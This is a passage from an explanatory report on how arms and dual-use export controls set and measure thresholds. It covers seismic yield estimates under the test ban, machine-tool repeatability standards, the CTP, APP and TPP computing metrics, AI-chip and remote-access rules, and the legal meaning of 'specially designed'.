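Yet the two sides argued about compliance for more than a decade. Seismologists had to detect a Soviet explosion from waves that had crossed thousands of kilometres of rock, tell it from an earthquake and estimate its yield, the energy it released. At 150 kilotons the first two steps were easy, but estimating the yield was "remarkably contentious", according to *Seismic methods for verifying test ban treaties*, a conference paper from the time of the dispute.

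American scientists knew the yields of their own tests in Nevada and could draw a curve relating seismic signal strength to yield. But the rock under the Soviet test site in eastern Kazakhstan weakens P waves, the fastest seismic waves, less than the rock under Nevada does, so the Nevada curve overestimated the yields of Soviet tests.

In a hypothetical but realistic case, a signal's magnitude rises by 0.75 for every tenfold increase in yield, and the Kazakh rock adds 0.3. An analyst who uses the Nevada curve will then overestimate the yield by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.75), or about 2.5, so a lawful test of 120 kilotons will look like one of 300.

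In 1977 the US government began correcting its estimates of Soviet test yields for differences in geology. *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, treated the correction as a way to avoid confronting Moscow, since it turned tests of apparently 300 kilotons into lawful ones. But *Yields of Soviet underground nuclear explosions from seismic surface waves*, a 1984 paper in the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, used a different kind of wave to estimate yields and confirmed a large bias in the uncorrected figures. *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) attributed false claims of Soviet cheating to the neglect of geology. The Reagan administration nevertheless called several Soviet tests a "likely violation". In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, reported that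 statistical studies of the Soviet tests pointed to a yield limit consistent with 150 kilotons.

Those studies looked at many tests together, which is the only fair method when measurements are noisy. If estimates scatter evenly around the truth, half of all tests at exactly 150 kilotons will appear to break the treaty. A single high estimate therefore proves little, and a country that repeatedly tests up to the limit will produce several even if it never exceeds it.

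Van der Vink and Paine argue that opponents of a test ban misrepresented the scatter as a fatal flaw in seismic monitoring. Paine had worked on nuclear testing for Senator Edward Kennedy, so he was not neutral, but the seismological findings support his argument.

Close-range measurement ended the quarrel. CORRTEX, an American method, tracks the shock wave through the rock near the explosion, which requires equipment at the other side's test site. In 1988 the two countries measured a test in Kazakhstan with both methods, as part of their Joint Verification Experiments. The experiments succeeded, and the treaty was ratified on 11 December 1990, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The new rules provided for seismic and close-range measurement of tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons. The testing country's declaration thus decided which tests the other side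 would measure, but the 50-kiloton threshold was far enough below the 150-kiloton limit that an honest mistake in the planned yield would not put an unmeasured test over the limit.

### Testing less, and limits that replace range

If a performance line is based on tests, owners have a reason to test less. Under the INF rule, a government could keep a ballistic missile legal by never flying it to its full range. A developer could similarly keep an AI model under a score limit by testing it half-heartedly. Less testing also leaves the owner less confident, and generals may not want to rely on a missile that has never flown the distance. This loss of confidence gives limits on testing some force. The loss is smaller for a missile that falls just short of the line in tests, because engineers can calculate the remaining distance fairly well.

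The inspectors in Iraq responded by limiting things that are easier to check than range. In 1994 they told Iraq to keep the diameter of its liquid-fuelled missiles below 600 mm. They also banned Iraq from using engines from the SA-2, a Soviet air-defence missile, in ballistic missiles. Diameter is easy to measure, and for a given length, the amount of propellant a missile can hold grows with the square of its diameter. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, pointed out that widening the Al Samoud from 500 to 760 mm made room for 2.3 times as much propellant. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, inspectors also set the limit because they thought Iraq could not fit a nuclear warhead on a narrower missile.

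Iraq never formally accepted these restrictions, but it built no missiles that broke them while inspectors were in the country. UNMOVIC credited the restrictions with preventing forbidden missiles in those years. They operated alongside cameras, tags and visits, so the result can't be attributed to the diameter limit alone.

Such proxies can misclassify weapons as easily as range can. A wide missile that flies only 100 km would break a diameter limit, while the Al Fatah, which was only 500 mm wide, flew 161 km. The inspectors had also capped the size of propellant mixers for solid-fuelled missiles like the Al Fatah at 210 litres, to prevent Iraq from making large motors. Iraq stayed within the cap by mixing five batches for each motor, though it still had trouble making the motors work.

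## Who says how a parameter is to be measured?

Control-list entries for machines and sensors, like the MTCR's definition of range, often have to settle the test as well as the number.

Wassenaar's entry on machine tools, 2.B.1, goes further than most in doing this. Machine tools cut metal and other hard materials into shape, usually under computer control. Factories use them to make engines and moulds, but the best ones can also make parts for missiles, submarines and the centrifuges that enrich uranium. The NSG therefore controls machine tools too, in entry 1.B.2 of its Dual-Use List. The EU and the UK number the two entries 2B001 and 2B201.

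### The parts of entry 2B001

In the UK government's December 2025 text, 2B001 covers tools for cutting metals, ceramics or composites that "can be equipped" with computer control, according to the maker's specification. Leaving out the computer therefore does not exempt a machine. Six paragraphs then cover turning, milling, grinding, cutting with electric sparks, cutting with jets or beams, and drilling very deep holes.

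The first three paragraphs rely mainly on unidirectional positioning repeatability. A tester sends a moving part of the machine to the same point several times from the same side and records how widely the stopping points scatter. Less scatter means a better machine, so the thresholds are upper limits. The main thresholds are listed below in micrometres (µm), or thousandths of a millimetre. An axis is a direction in which the machine can move or turn, and its travel is how far it can move.

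| Machine | Axes that work together | Travel under 1 m | 1 m to under 4 m | 4 m or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning | 2 or more | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Milling | 3 linear and 1 rotary | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Milling | 5 or more | 0.9 | 1.4 | 6.0 |
| Grinding | 3 or 4 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Grinding | 5 or more | 1.1 | 1.4 | 6.0 |

A higher threshold covers more machines. Large five-axis machines have the highest thresholds, probably because precision is harder to achieve over a long distance and because these machines can tilt the tool as it cuts, which helps make curved parts such as propeller blades.

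Whether a rule joins its conditions with "and" or "or" matters as much as the figures. Under 2B001, a milling machine has to meet the condition on axes *and* the one on repeatability, but only one linear axis has to be good enough. Suppose a five-axis machine has a repeatability of 1.5 µm on an axis of 1.5 m, 1.2 µm on one of 0.6 m and 0.85 µm on one of 0.8 m. It is listed because of the third axis alone. The NSG's milling entry joins its conditions with "or", so a machine is listed if it is accurate to within 6 µm, has two rotary axes for shaping work, or moves five axes together. A five-axis machine that is not precise enough for 2B001 is therefore on the NSG's list, unless its longest axis exceeds 2 m and has an accuracy worse than 30 µm.

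Notes to 2B001 exempt some machines that meet its numerical thresholds, including tools limited to making crankshafts, cutters, engraved jewellery or dental prostheses. They also exempt lathes specially designed for contact lenses, provided their controllers accept only ophthalmic software for programming parts and the lathes have no vacuum chuck, which holds the work by suction. Without those conditions, a buyer could use an exempt contact-lens lathe for other precision work.

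The technical notes explain how to count and measure axes. For example, an axis that only reshapes the grinding wheel does not count toward the total, but a tilting spindle counts as a rotary axis. For axes longer than 4 m, testers measure several 2 m segments and report the best result. If three segments of a 10 m axis score 5.8, 6.5 and 7.1 µm, the axis scores 5.8 and falls within the 6.0 µm limit, although the average is about 6.5.

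### Test conditions

A limit of 6 µm would be ambiguous without rules for how to measure it. A metre of steel lengthens by about 12 µm when it warms by one degree Celsius, so a small change in temperature could determine whether the same machine is controlled.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group therefore sets test conditions in its definition of "positioning accuracy":

- The machine and the measuring equipment stay at the same temperature for 12 hours before the test and throughout it, and the machine's slides keep moving during the wait.
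- The measuring equipment is at least four times as accurate as the machine should be.
- The supply voltage stays within 10% of its rated value.
- The slides move at full speed, or at no more than 50 mm a minute on machines that make optical-quality surfaces.

These conditions matter because an exporter who wants to avoid a licence benefits from a bad score, which a cold machine or a poor instrument would help to produce. But the exporter's sales department wants a good score because customers pay for accuracy, and this probably does as much as the rules to discourage misleading figures.

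The definition of a unit can also matter. In 2019 the NSG's members changed the unit in their entry on mass spectrometers, instruments that sort atoms by mass, from "amu" to "u" or dalton. The chair's letter, in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of Kazakhstan* (2019), explained that the new unit was more strictly defined and removed a possible legal loophole.

### One machine, several scores

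Both machine-tool entries refer to ISO 230-2, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), for the procedure and the formula. The standard has had four editions, in 1988, 1997, 2006 and 2014, and they do not all give the same result.

Under every edition, the tester sends an axis to a series of target positions, normally five times from each side, and records how far it stops from the target. For each position and direction, the tester then works out the average error, x̄, and the standard deviation, s, which measures the scatter of the readings. The accuracy of the axis is

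A = (largest value of x̄ + k·s) − (smallest value of x̄ − k·s),

where the largest and smallest values are taken over all positions and both directions. The 1988 edition sets k at 3, and the later editions set it at 2.

Consider a milling machine with three linear axes and one rotary axis. One linear axis has a travel of 80 cm, and the others are much less precise. These are the readings at the two positions with the most extreme errors:

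| Position and direction | Five readings (µm from target) | x̄ | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 mm, moving forward | 1.3, 1.3, 1.8, 2.3, 2.3 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| 700 mm, moving backward | −2.3, −2.3, −1.8, −1.3, −1.3 | −1.8 | 0.5 |

Suppose the scatter is the same at every other position. Under the 1988 edition, A is (1.8 + 1.5) − (−1.8 − 1.5), or 6.6 µm. Under the later editions, it is (1.8 + 1.0) − (−1.8 − 1.0), or 5.6 µm. The NSG's limit for milling machines is 6 µm, so the machine is controlled only if A is calculated with the later formula.

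No fixed factor converts scores under the 1988 edition into scores under a newer one, because the difference depends on how much of a machine's error is scatter. A machine that scores exactly 6 µm under the 1988 edition can score anything from 4 µm under a newer one, if all its error is scatter, to 6 µm, if none of it is. If the NSG's members cited a newer edition and kept the 6 µm limit, they would control more machines, but if they lowered the limit to 4 µm, they would release some that they control now.

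Wassenaar's members used to rely on positioning accuracy as well, but their present parameter uses only the scatter. For each direction, the tester takes four times the standard deviation (4s) at the position where it is largest. The smaller of the two results is the score. The example machine scores 2.0 µm, well above the 0.9 µm limit.

A likely reason for the change is that software can improve accuracy without changing the machine's mechanical parts. If the machine always stops 1.8 µm too far at one position, its computer can store that error and subtract it. With perfect correction everywhere, all the averages in the example become zero, and the 1988 accuracy improves from 6.6 to 3.0 µm. The scatter is unpredictable, so the software cannot remove it, and the repeatability stays at 2.0 µm. The NSG deals with this by measuring accuracy "with all compensations available" and requiring testers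 to fit any compensation that the maker will export with the machine, but a buyer might obtain better software later.

### Which edition applies?

Standards writers distinguish dated references, such as "ISO 230-2:2014", which mean only that edition, from undated ones, which mean whichever edition is current. Control lists contain both. The bearings entry in the UK list refers to a tolerance class in "ISO 492" without a year, so ISO could change which bearings need a licence by revising the standard, without a vote by any government. The NSG defines "contouring control", the coordinated movement of axes, by reference to a 1994 standard "as amended".

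Dated references prevent such surprises, but they go out of date. The NSG's July 2023 list still used the 1988 edition of the ISO standard for machine tools, 26 years after ISO had replaced it. The EU's 2025 update incorporated the NSG's July 2024 list, and the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* records no change to 2B201. The UK text of December 2025 cites the 1988 edition in 2B201 and the 2014 edition in 2B001, so a maker may have to apply two formulas to one machine. *Check your material master*, a guide from the export-control software seller AEB, gives 20 November 2026 as the date of the next EU list and mentions no machine-tool change among the main changes.

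Under a footnote to 2B201, makers who use the 1997 or 2006 edition of ISO 230/2 should consult the authorities, which leaves each government to decide how to convert the result. The British copy of the footnote still refers them to the authorities of an EU member state. The 1988 edition also appears outside the two main entries. *Other arms- and WMD-related goods and technology*, a schedule in UK law, covers other machine tools accurate to 30 µm or better "according to ISO 230/2 (1988)".

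ISO is a federation of national standards bodies. Committees of engineers, many of them from the companies that build the machines, draft its standards, and the national bodies vote on them. China belongs to ISO but not to Wassenaar, so it can help write the test that Wassenaar's members use to decide which machines need a licence. Those members still choose the threshold and which edition of the standard to cite.

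ISO also sells its standards, so an exporter who needs the formula has to buy the standard, although anyone can read the UK list online for free. ISO has replaced the 1988 edition three times. Both entries also accept "national equivalents". The UK Military List uses the similar term "equivalent standards" and defines them as comparable standards that at least one Wassenaar state recognises.

### Makers' stated values

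Makers do not have to test every machine they export. Under both lists, they can measure five machines of a model, average the results for each axis, and use the averages as the "stated" values for the whole model. If the five score 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 µm on a short axis, the stated value is 0.96 µm. The 0.9 µm limit then does not cover the model, although it would cover two of the five machines if the maker tested them individually.

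Neither the NSG text nor the note to 2B001 requires the maker to choose the five machines at random. The NSG accepts a stated value only if the national authorities have received and accepted it, which the note to 2B001 does not require.

Both lists do have a rule for models close to the limit. If a model's stated repeatability is within 0.7 µm of the limit in 2B001, the maker should confirm the figure every 18 months. Under the NSG's entry, the same duty applies to milling and turning machines with a stated accuracy of 8 µm or better, 2 µm beyond the limit. If the example model's stated value were 6.6 µm, its maker would have to keep checking it. The rule makes sense because a production line may improve over the years while the figure in the brochure stays the same.

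ISO added measurement uncertainty to the standard in 2006, but Wassenaar's members tell officials not to consider it. A result of 0.92 µm is outside a limit of 0.9 µm even if the instrument could be wrong by 0.1 µm. This gives exporters a clear answer, though near the limit the answer may depend on measurement error.

### Measuring without an ISO standard

Drafters can also write the test themselves, as they did for pressure transducers, which are sensors that turn pressure into an electrical signal. The NSG lists them among equipment for enriching uranium. Entry 2B230 covers corrosion-resistant transducers that meet one of two accuracy tests, depending on their full scale. If the full scale is below 13 kilopascals (kPa), about an eighth of normal air pressure, the error must be less than 1% of full scale. If it is 13 kPa or more, the error must be less than 130 pascals, or 1%, when the sensor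 measures 13 kPa.

The entry cites no standard for measuring accuracy, but a technical note defines accuracy as including three kinds of error at ambient temperature: departure from a straight-line response, differences between readings taken as pressure rises and as it falls, and scatter between repeated readings. A maker's brochure may use another definition. Suppose a maker advertises a 100 kPa sensor as accurate to 0.2% of full scale, or 200 pascals, and includes the effect of temperature changes in that figure. The sensor appears to be outside the entry, but its error at 13 kPa and room temperature might be only 100 pascals, which would put it on the list.

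The question is harder to answer for quantum computers. The EU added an entry for them, 4A506, in its 2025 update. The law firm Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* describes the "500" series as holding items that EU member states supported but that others had blocked at the multilateral level. The EU therefore set these parameters without the agreement of all Wassenaar members. Cooley's *EU Issues 2025 Update to Dual-Use Control List* notes that the update also covers supporting equipment, such as cryogenic cooling systems.

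A quantum computer stores information in qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits. The number of qubits alone is a poor measure of a machine's capability, because operations on them often fail. If a program needs 1,000 operations on pairs of qubits and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance of an error-free run is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. If each has a 1 in 100 chance of failing, the chance of an error-free run is about 0.004%, however many qubits the machine has. Drafters of quantum controls therefore combine a qubit count with an error rate.

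The qubit count and the error rate both depend on measurement choices similar to those ISO settled long ago for machine tools. A chip may have 120 qubits, of which 112 work. Testers may report the average error over all pairs of qubits or only over the best pairs. They may also test one pair at a time, which usually gives a lower error rate than running many pairs at once, because neighbouring qubits disturb each other. A maker who wanted to avoid the control would count only the 112 working qubits and measure the error with the whole chip running.

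## What happens to a threshold when the technology keeps improving?

A machine tool that met the NSG's 6 µm limit twenty years ago is still precise, but a computer that met the American limit of the mid-1990s is slower than a cheap phone. When technology overtakes a threshold, a government can raise it, measure something else, exempt ordinary goods, or control the use instead of the item. Governments have tried all four on computers, chips and encryption.

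### From CTP to APP

Until 1998 the United States controlled computers on national security grounds if they performed at 260 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) or more. It then raised the threshold to 2,000 MTOPS, and later raised it again. These figures measured composite theoretical performance (CTP), which combined a computer's speeds on long and short numbers, where length is the number of bits (binary digits) used to store a number.

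BIS's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that CTP ranked computers badly by the early 2000s. Cheap processors had gained instructions for handling short numbers in sound and video, and CTP counted these, overstating the processors' value for scientific work by up to a factor of two. CTP also failed to distinguish clusters of ordinary processors from vector supercomputers, which are specially ordered machines that work on whole lists of numbers at once and matter more for national security.

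Officials had looked at alternatives since 1999, from simply counting processors to including the speed of a computer's memory or internal links. They found that these were hard to define or required even more confidential data from makers. In December 2005 Wassenaar's members chose a simpler formula, adjusted peak performance (APP), which the United States adopted on 24 April 2006:

APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

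The formula multiplies each processor's peak speed on 64-bit numbers (R), in trillions of operations a second, by a weight (W) of 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others, then adds the results. The new threshold was 0.75 weighted teraflops (WT). A cluster of ordinary processors with a total speed of 2 trillion operations a second scores 0.6 WT and falls below the threshold, while a vector machine half as fast scores 0.9 WT and exceeds it. BIS called the 0.3 "a rough approximation" of how the two types compare in practice, so the score depends on a judgement about types of processor as well as on their speed.

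The threshold also reflected what officials thought they could still control. Chinese clusters built from ordinary parts were already on the list of the world's 500 fastest computers, and BIS cited them as a reason for setting the threshold at 0.75 WT. Wassenaar's members set a separate level of 0.04 WT for computer software and technology. They allowed for two years of progress by basing it on the chips that manufacturers expected to be producing by the end of 2007.

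When BIS replaced CTP with APP, it had to convert every older threshold stated in CTP. It took a chip whose CTP matched the old threshold, calculated the chip's APP and rounded up. One anti-terrorism threshold of 6 MTOPS, about the speed of Intel's 386 processor from 1985, became 0.00001 WT. BIS also found that a special review procedure exempted controlled computers of 500 MTOPS or less, although no computer that slow had been under national security control since 1998.

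Wassenaar's members then kept the formula and raised the threshold. They agreed to the first increase in December 2009, according to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*, and to a second two years later. The United States adopted the second through BIS's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2011 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2012). Visual Compliance's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* records a third increase, and BIS's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016) records a fourth.

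US law complicated raising the threshold every two years, because it required the President to report to Congress 60 days before changing the level for certain countries. The report on the December 2009 increase went to Congress on 7 February 2011, 14 months after the agreement. American exporters began to benefit from that increase less than a year before the next one.

### Total processing performance

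APP ignores operations on numbers shorter than 64 bits. That suited officials in 2006, who were mainly worried about scientific simulation. But developers train AI models mostly with numbers of 16 bits or fewer, and AI chips handle these many times faster than 64-bit numbers. APP therefore misses most of what an AI chip can do.

In October 2022 BIS created a new entry for chips, ECCN 3A090, that counts short numbers again. Its measure is now called total processing performance (TPP):

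TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. In each operation, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, which is the basic step in running a neural network. The formula multiplies MacTOPS by 2 because the multiplication and the addition count as separate operations. It also multiplies by the bit length so that a maker can't change the score by choosing a different number format. For example, a chip that handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit numbers has the same TPP for both.

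Nvidia's H100 AI chip has a peak speed of about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 494.75 trillion multiply-accumulates. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 494.75 × 16, or 15,832, the figure given in National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Nvidia also advertises a speed twice as high, which assumes that the chip can skip many multiplications by zero, but BIS does not count it.

### Chips built just under the line

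The October 2022 version of 3A090 covered a chip only if it combined high processing performance with fast links to other chips. Links matter because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 for Chinese customers that had slower links but kept most of the originals' speed on low-precision calculations. Nvidia could legally sell both to China without a licence.

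BIS redrafted the entry a year later. It dropped link speed and introduced performance density, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023) explains that the new parameter was meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match one restricted chip. These are the limits that took effect on 17 November 2023:

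| TPP | Performance density | Paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | 3A090.a |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | 3A090.a |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | 3A090.b |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 | 3A090.b |

Under the first row alone, the A800 and H800 need a licence however slow their links are. The other rows cover chips with lower TPP. A chip with a TPP of 2,000 has a density of 6.7 on 300 mm² of silicon, which puts it in paragraph .a. On 500 mm² its density is 4, which puts it in .b, and on 800 mm² it is 2.5, which is outside both. A maker can avoid the controls by using more silicon for the same speed, but each chip then costs more to make. Chips with a TPP below 1,600 are outside 3A090 at any density. Ten chips with a TPP of 1,590 each have slightly more total TPP than one H100, although a buyer would lose some of that speed in moving data between them.

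Besides setting new limits, BIS required sellers to notify the government before exporting chips that fell below the top limits but could still undermine the rule's purpose. Mondaq calls this category a "gray zone". Some had also complained that only a small group of specialists could understand the 2022 rule. BIS rejected the criticism in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) but still simplified the calculations in response. It would not agree to long notice periods for new rules, arguing that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile.

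### What the January 2026 rule added

The TPP threshold of 4,800 has not changed since 2022, while chips have become much faster. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, more than seven times the threshold. Officials raised the APP threshold for computers to stop controlling machines that foreign buyers could get anyway. The chip threshold has probably stayed fixed because the chip rules have a different aim. They are meant to keep China from getting powerful chips at all, and raising the threshold would give it more computing power.

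In January 2026, BIS eased the rule for some chips without changing 3A090. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that BIS would refuse exports to China and Macau of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. BIS now reviews applications for these chips case by case. The chips still need a licence, so the new thresholds determine how officials treat an application, much as the MTCR's categories do for missiles.

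BIS named Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X has a TPP of 20,919, just 81 below the limit of 21,000, so officials may well have chosen that limit to include it. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, and its main advantage is faster memory, which TPP doesn't measure. Memory speed matters because a chip running a large model often has to wait for data. In 2006 officials decided against using memory bandwidth as a measure, partly because it was hard to define. The 2026 rule has several notes on what counts, and one requires makers to include all traffic with memory chips in either memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth.

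Other conditions make it harder to design a chip to fit the rule. The easier review applies only to chips that were already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, and exporters must explain any change in a chip's specifications since launch. The total TPP of a chip's shipments to China and Macau can't exceed half of what US customers have received. An American laboratory with no stake in the sale must confirm the specifications of every shipment, and it may test a sample it picks itself. Makers of machine tools, by contrast, can choose the five machines whose average decides whether a model is listed.

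### Encryption and the 56-bit limit

Encryption controls developed differently. The Wassenaar entry, numbered 5A002 in the EU and UK lists, covers products that use symmetric encryption with a key longer than 56 bits. In symmetric encryption, the same secret key encrypts and decrypts a message. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 56-bit key has about 7.2 × 10^16 possible values, so a machine that tries a trillion a second could try them all in about 20 hours. With a 128-bit key, the same machine would need about 10^19 years.

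Web browsers, phones and banking apps have long used keys of 128 bits or more, which puts them over the 56-bit limit. Raising the limit would not have separated banking apps from military radios, since both may use the same cipher. The members kept it at 56 bits and exempted some products instead. The main exemption, the Cryptography Note, covers products sold to the general public in shops or online, if users cannot easily change the encryption and can install the product without much help from the supplier.

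The exemptions now decide most cases, and the number does little except exclude encryption too weak to matter. The exemptions also need updating. According to BIS's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary*, the 2016 rule that raised the APP level for computers included a part titled "Information Security Update and Simplification".

BIS has used a similar exemption for chips. In October 2022 it also created a lower tier, 3A991.p, for chips that can perform at least 8 trillion operations a second, according to Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). The chips in ordinary phones can do that, so the 2023 redraft let 3A991.p chips use an existing licence exception for consumer communication devices.

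### Renting chips instead of buying them

A threshold for a single chip does not restrict a customer who uses the chip remotely. Chinese companies that could not buy the best AI chips could rent time on them in data centres in other countries, notably in South-East Asia. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had earlier advised that its rules did not cover supplying computing capacity as a service, because the supplier sent the user no goods, software or technology.

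Since 19 November 2026, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required exporters to get a licence if they know that advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere outside the United States, that gives companies from restricted countries access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. The restricted countries are Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. A company counts if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of them. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips concerned, so 758 H100s, at 15,832 each, exceed the threshold.

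BIS had already set limits on total TPP in its January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, which gave many countries a quota of 790,000,000 TPP each, or roughly 50,000 high-end chips, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. BIS never enforced that rule, and the November rule formally rescinded it, including its control on AI model weights. The quotas limited how many chips a country could receive, whereas the new threshold limits how much of a data centre's capacity certain customers can use.

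The drafters anticipated some ways around the threshold. Sites that share work over a network count as one, so a company cannot avoid the threshold by splitting its capacity between two buildings. A data centre that bought its chips for European customers also needs a licence for them if it later rents enough of them to a Chinese company (National Law Review, 2026). Data centres that were already above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Public comments are due by 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), so BIS may still revise the threshold.

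Computing that runs only commercial recommender systems is exempt. The definition, quoted in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), covers tools "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content to users. These systems may run on the same chips that a company uses to train a language model, so the exemption depends entirely on what the computing is for. Anyone relying on the exemption must file a report with BIS.

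Like the CWC's controls on Schedule 3 exports, the rule relies on documents. Exporters must obtain evidence of how the data centre screens its customers, including who owns them. If the data centre will not or cannot provide this evidence, BIS presumes that the exporter knew about the restricted use unless the exporter resolves the doubt before the sale.

The threshold also leaves out time. TPP measures speed, so 12,000,000 TPP corresponds to 7.5 × 10^17 16-bit operations a second, or about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP over a year. Real training runs reach less than peak speed, but a customer just below the threshold could still train a large model by running the chips for longer. A data centre that rents 700 H100s to a Chinese company for two years supplies 21 times as much computing as one that rents it 800 for a month, but only the 800-chip rental needs a licence.

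BIS's power to do this is disputed. WilmerHale reads the rule as regulating a service provided by foreign companies, and points out that BIS had supported a bill to extend its authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. BIS says the rule is a logical extension of existing controls. It also now says that its 2023 rules already required a licence when a restricted company used more than half of a data centre's computing capacity, a reading that Morrison Foerster calls contestable.

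### Choosing between the four

Raising the threshold works when the purpose is to control only the most advanced items. It is also the easiest change for exporters, who can keep measuring as before. It makes less sense when the danger doesn't depend on how advanced other products are. Better missiles don't make a nuclear warhead less dangerous, which is a reason to keep the MTCR's 300 km range limit. Chips are somewhere in between. A chip with a TPP of 5,000 can be as useful to a weapons designer as it was in 2022, but restricting its export achieves less if Chinese companies can make or buy an equivalent.

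A new metric is justified when the old one ranks items wrongly, as CTP did in 2005 and APP does for AI. But it also sets a new limit that manufacturers can quickly design around, as they did with the A800 and H800. BIS has responded by adding parameters, each of which needs its own definitions and tests. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider thresholds for AI chips imperfect but feasible, provided that governments monitor and renegotiate them.

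Exempting mass-market goods suits encryption because almost everybody already has it, so refusing to sell it would not deprive a hostile army of anything. The exemption suits AI chips less well because someone who buys enough consumer chips can combine them, which means the chips can be dangerous even when they are widely sold.

Controls on use come closest to addressing the underlying worry, since the same 758 chips may recommend products to shoppers or train a model for an army. But officials have to rely on companies for information about foreign customers, and the companies don't want to lose those customers. Controls on use also depend on numbers that become outdated. With Nvidia's newer B300, at about 54,000 TPP, 223 chips are enough to pass the November threshold. If BIS leaves the threshold at 12,000,000, it will cover smaller and smaller installations with each new generation of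 chips.

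## What does "specially designed" mean, and why do lists need it?

Control lists can define a chip by its speed or a machine tool by its repeatability, but a bracket that holds a radio in a fighter aircraft has no measurable property that marks it as military. A threshold on strength would put thousands of car parts on the list. The same problem arises with the jigs that hold a missile casing during welding, and with most software. Drafters therefore control such things through their connection with something they can measure or name. An entry sets a number for a press or a missile and then adds the parts, tools and software "specially designed" for it.

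"Specially designed" has long been a fallback. In 1975 the American delegation told COCOM, Wassenaar's Cold War predecessor, that members used the term when they had found it difficult to define exactly what they wanted to embargo. The minutes came to light in a criminal trial, *United States v. Lachman*, and the judge, Woodlock (2003), quotes them at length because the defendants' guilt depended on the term's meaning.

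### A press just under the threshold

In April 1988 the American company Fiber Materials shipped a hot isostatic press to the Indian government. This kind of press uses heat and pressure to make materials denser and stronger, and carbon treated this way is suitable for rocket parts. The US list required a licence for presses with a cavity at least 5 inches across, and the cavity of this one measured 4.9 inches.

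The small press came with a control panel that could run five heating zones, although the press had only two and a switch turned the other three off. A month earlier, the company had signed a contract for a larger press with five zones, which a Swiss firm would make and ship directly to India. The small press did not exceed the 5-inch threshold for control, so prosecutors charged the defendants with exporting a panel "specially designed" for a press that did.

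After the jury convicted them, the defence found that officials had never agreed on what "specially designed" meant. One former director at the Commerce Department said that it covered any part with features that would let it work with a controlled press. A former licensing officer said that it covered only parts that could be used for nothing else, and witnesses remembered him telling exporters this at a conference in San Diego in March 1988, a month before the shipment. The panel also ran the 4.9-inch press, so it needed a licence only under the first reading.

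Woodlock called the defendants' conduct reprehensible but acquitted them because intelligent people could not have been certain what the rule meant. The appeals court reversed him, according to Export Law Blog. An industry coalition then complained that the ruling would harm hundreds of exporters, the trade newsletter WTTL reported. The convictions stood, but exporters still had no written definition.

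### The missile regime's three grades of wording

The MTCR's partners had written definitions into their Annex in 1991. They use three grades of wording, from narrow to broad.

| Wording | What must be true of the item | Example in the Annex |
|---|---|---|
| "Specially designed" | Its development gave it unique properties for a set purpose, and it has no other function or use | A machine that can make one type of component and no other |
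| "Designed or modified" | Its development or modification made it fit for a particular application, whatever else it can do | A titanium-coated pump designed for a missile, which could also move other corrosive fluids |
| "Usable in" or "capable of" | It suits the purpose, even if nobody designed or adapted it for that purpose | Any military-specification memory circuit, since it would work in a guidance system |

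Under the narrowest wording, an official must prove that an item has no other use. If the maker can show one genuine second use, the item is no longer "specially designed", even if every unit so far has gone into a missile. "Usable in" requires no evidence of design history, but it can cover very ordinary goods, so drafters normally combine it with a numerical threshold, as the MTCR does for rocket motors.

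Drafters choose between these words deliberately. Before 1991 the Annex covered controls for equipment "specially designed" to make rocket nozzles denser. When the partners adopted the narrow definition of "specially designed", they changed the wording of this entry to "designed or modified". An American official who had taken part in the talks explained that this kept the entry's coverage unchanged. At COCOM in 1986 the Americans likewise insisted on covering cameras "capable of" use underwater, because they wanted to control more than the cameras designed for that purpose.

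### "Especially designed or prepared"

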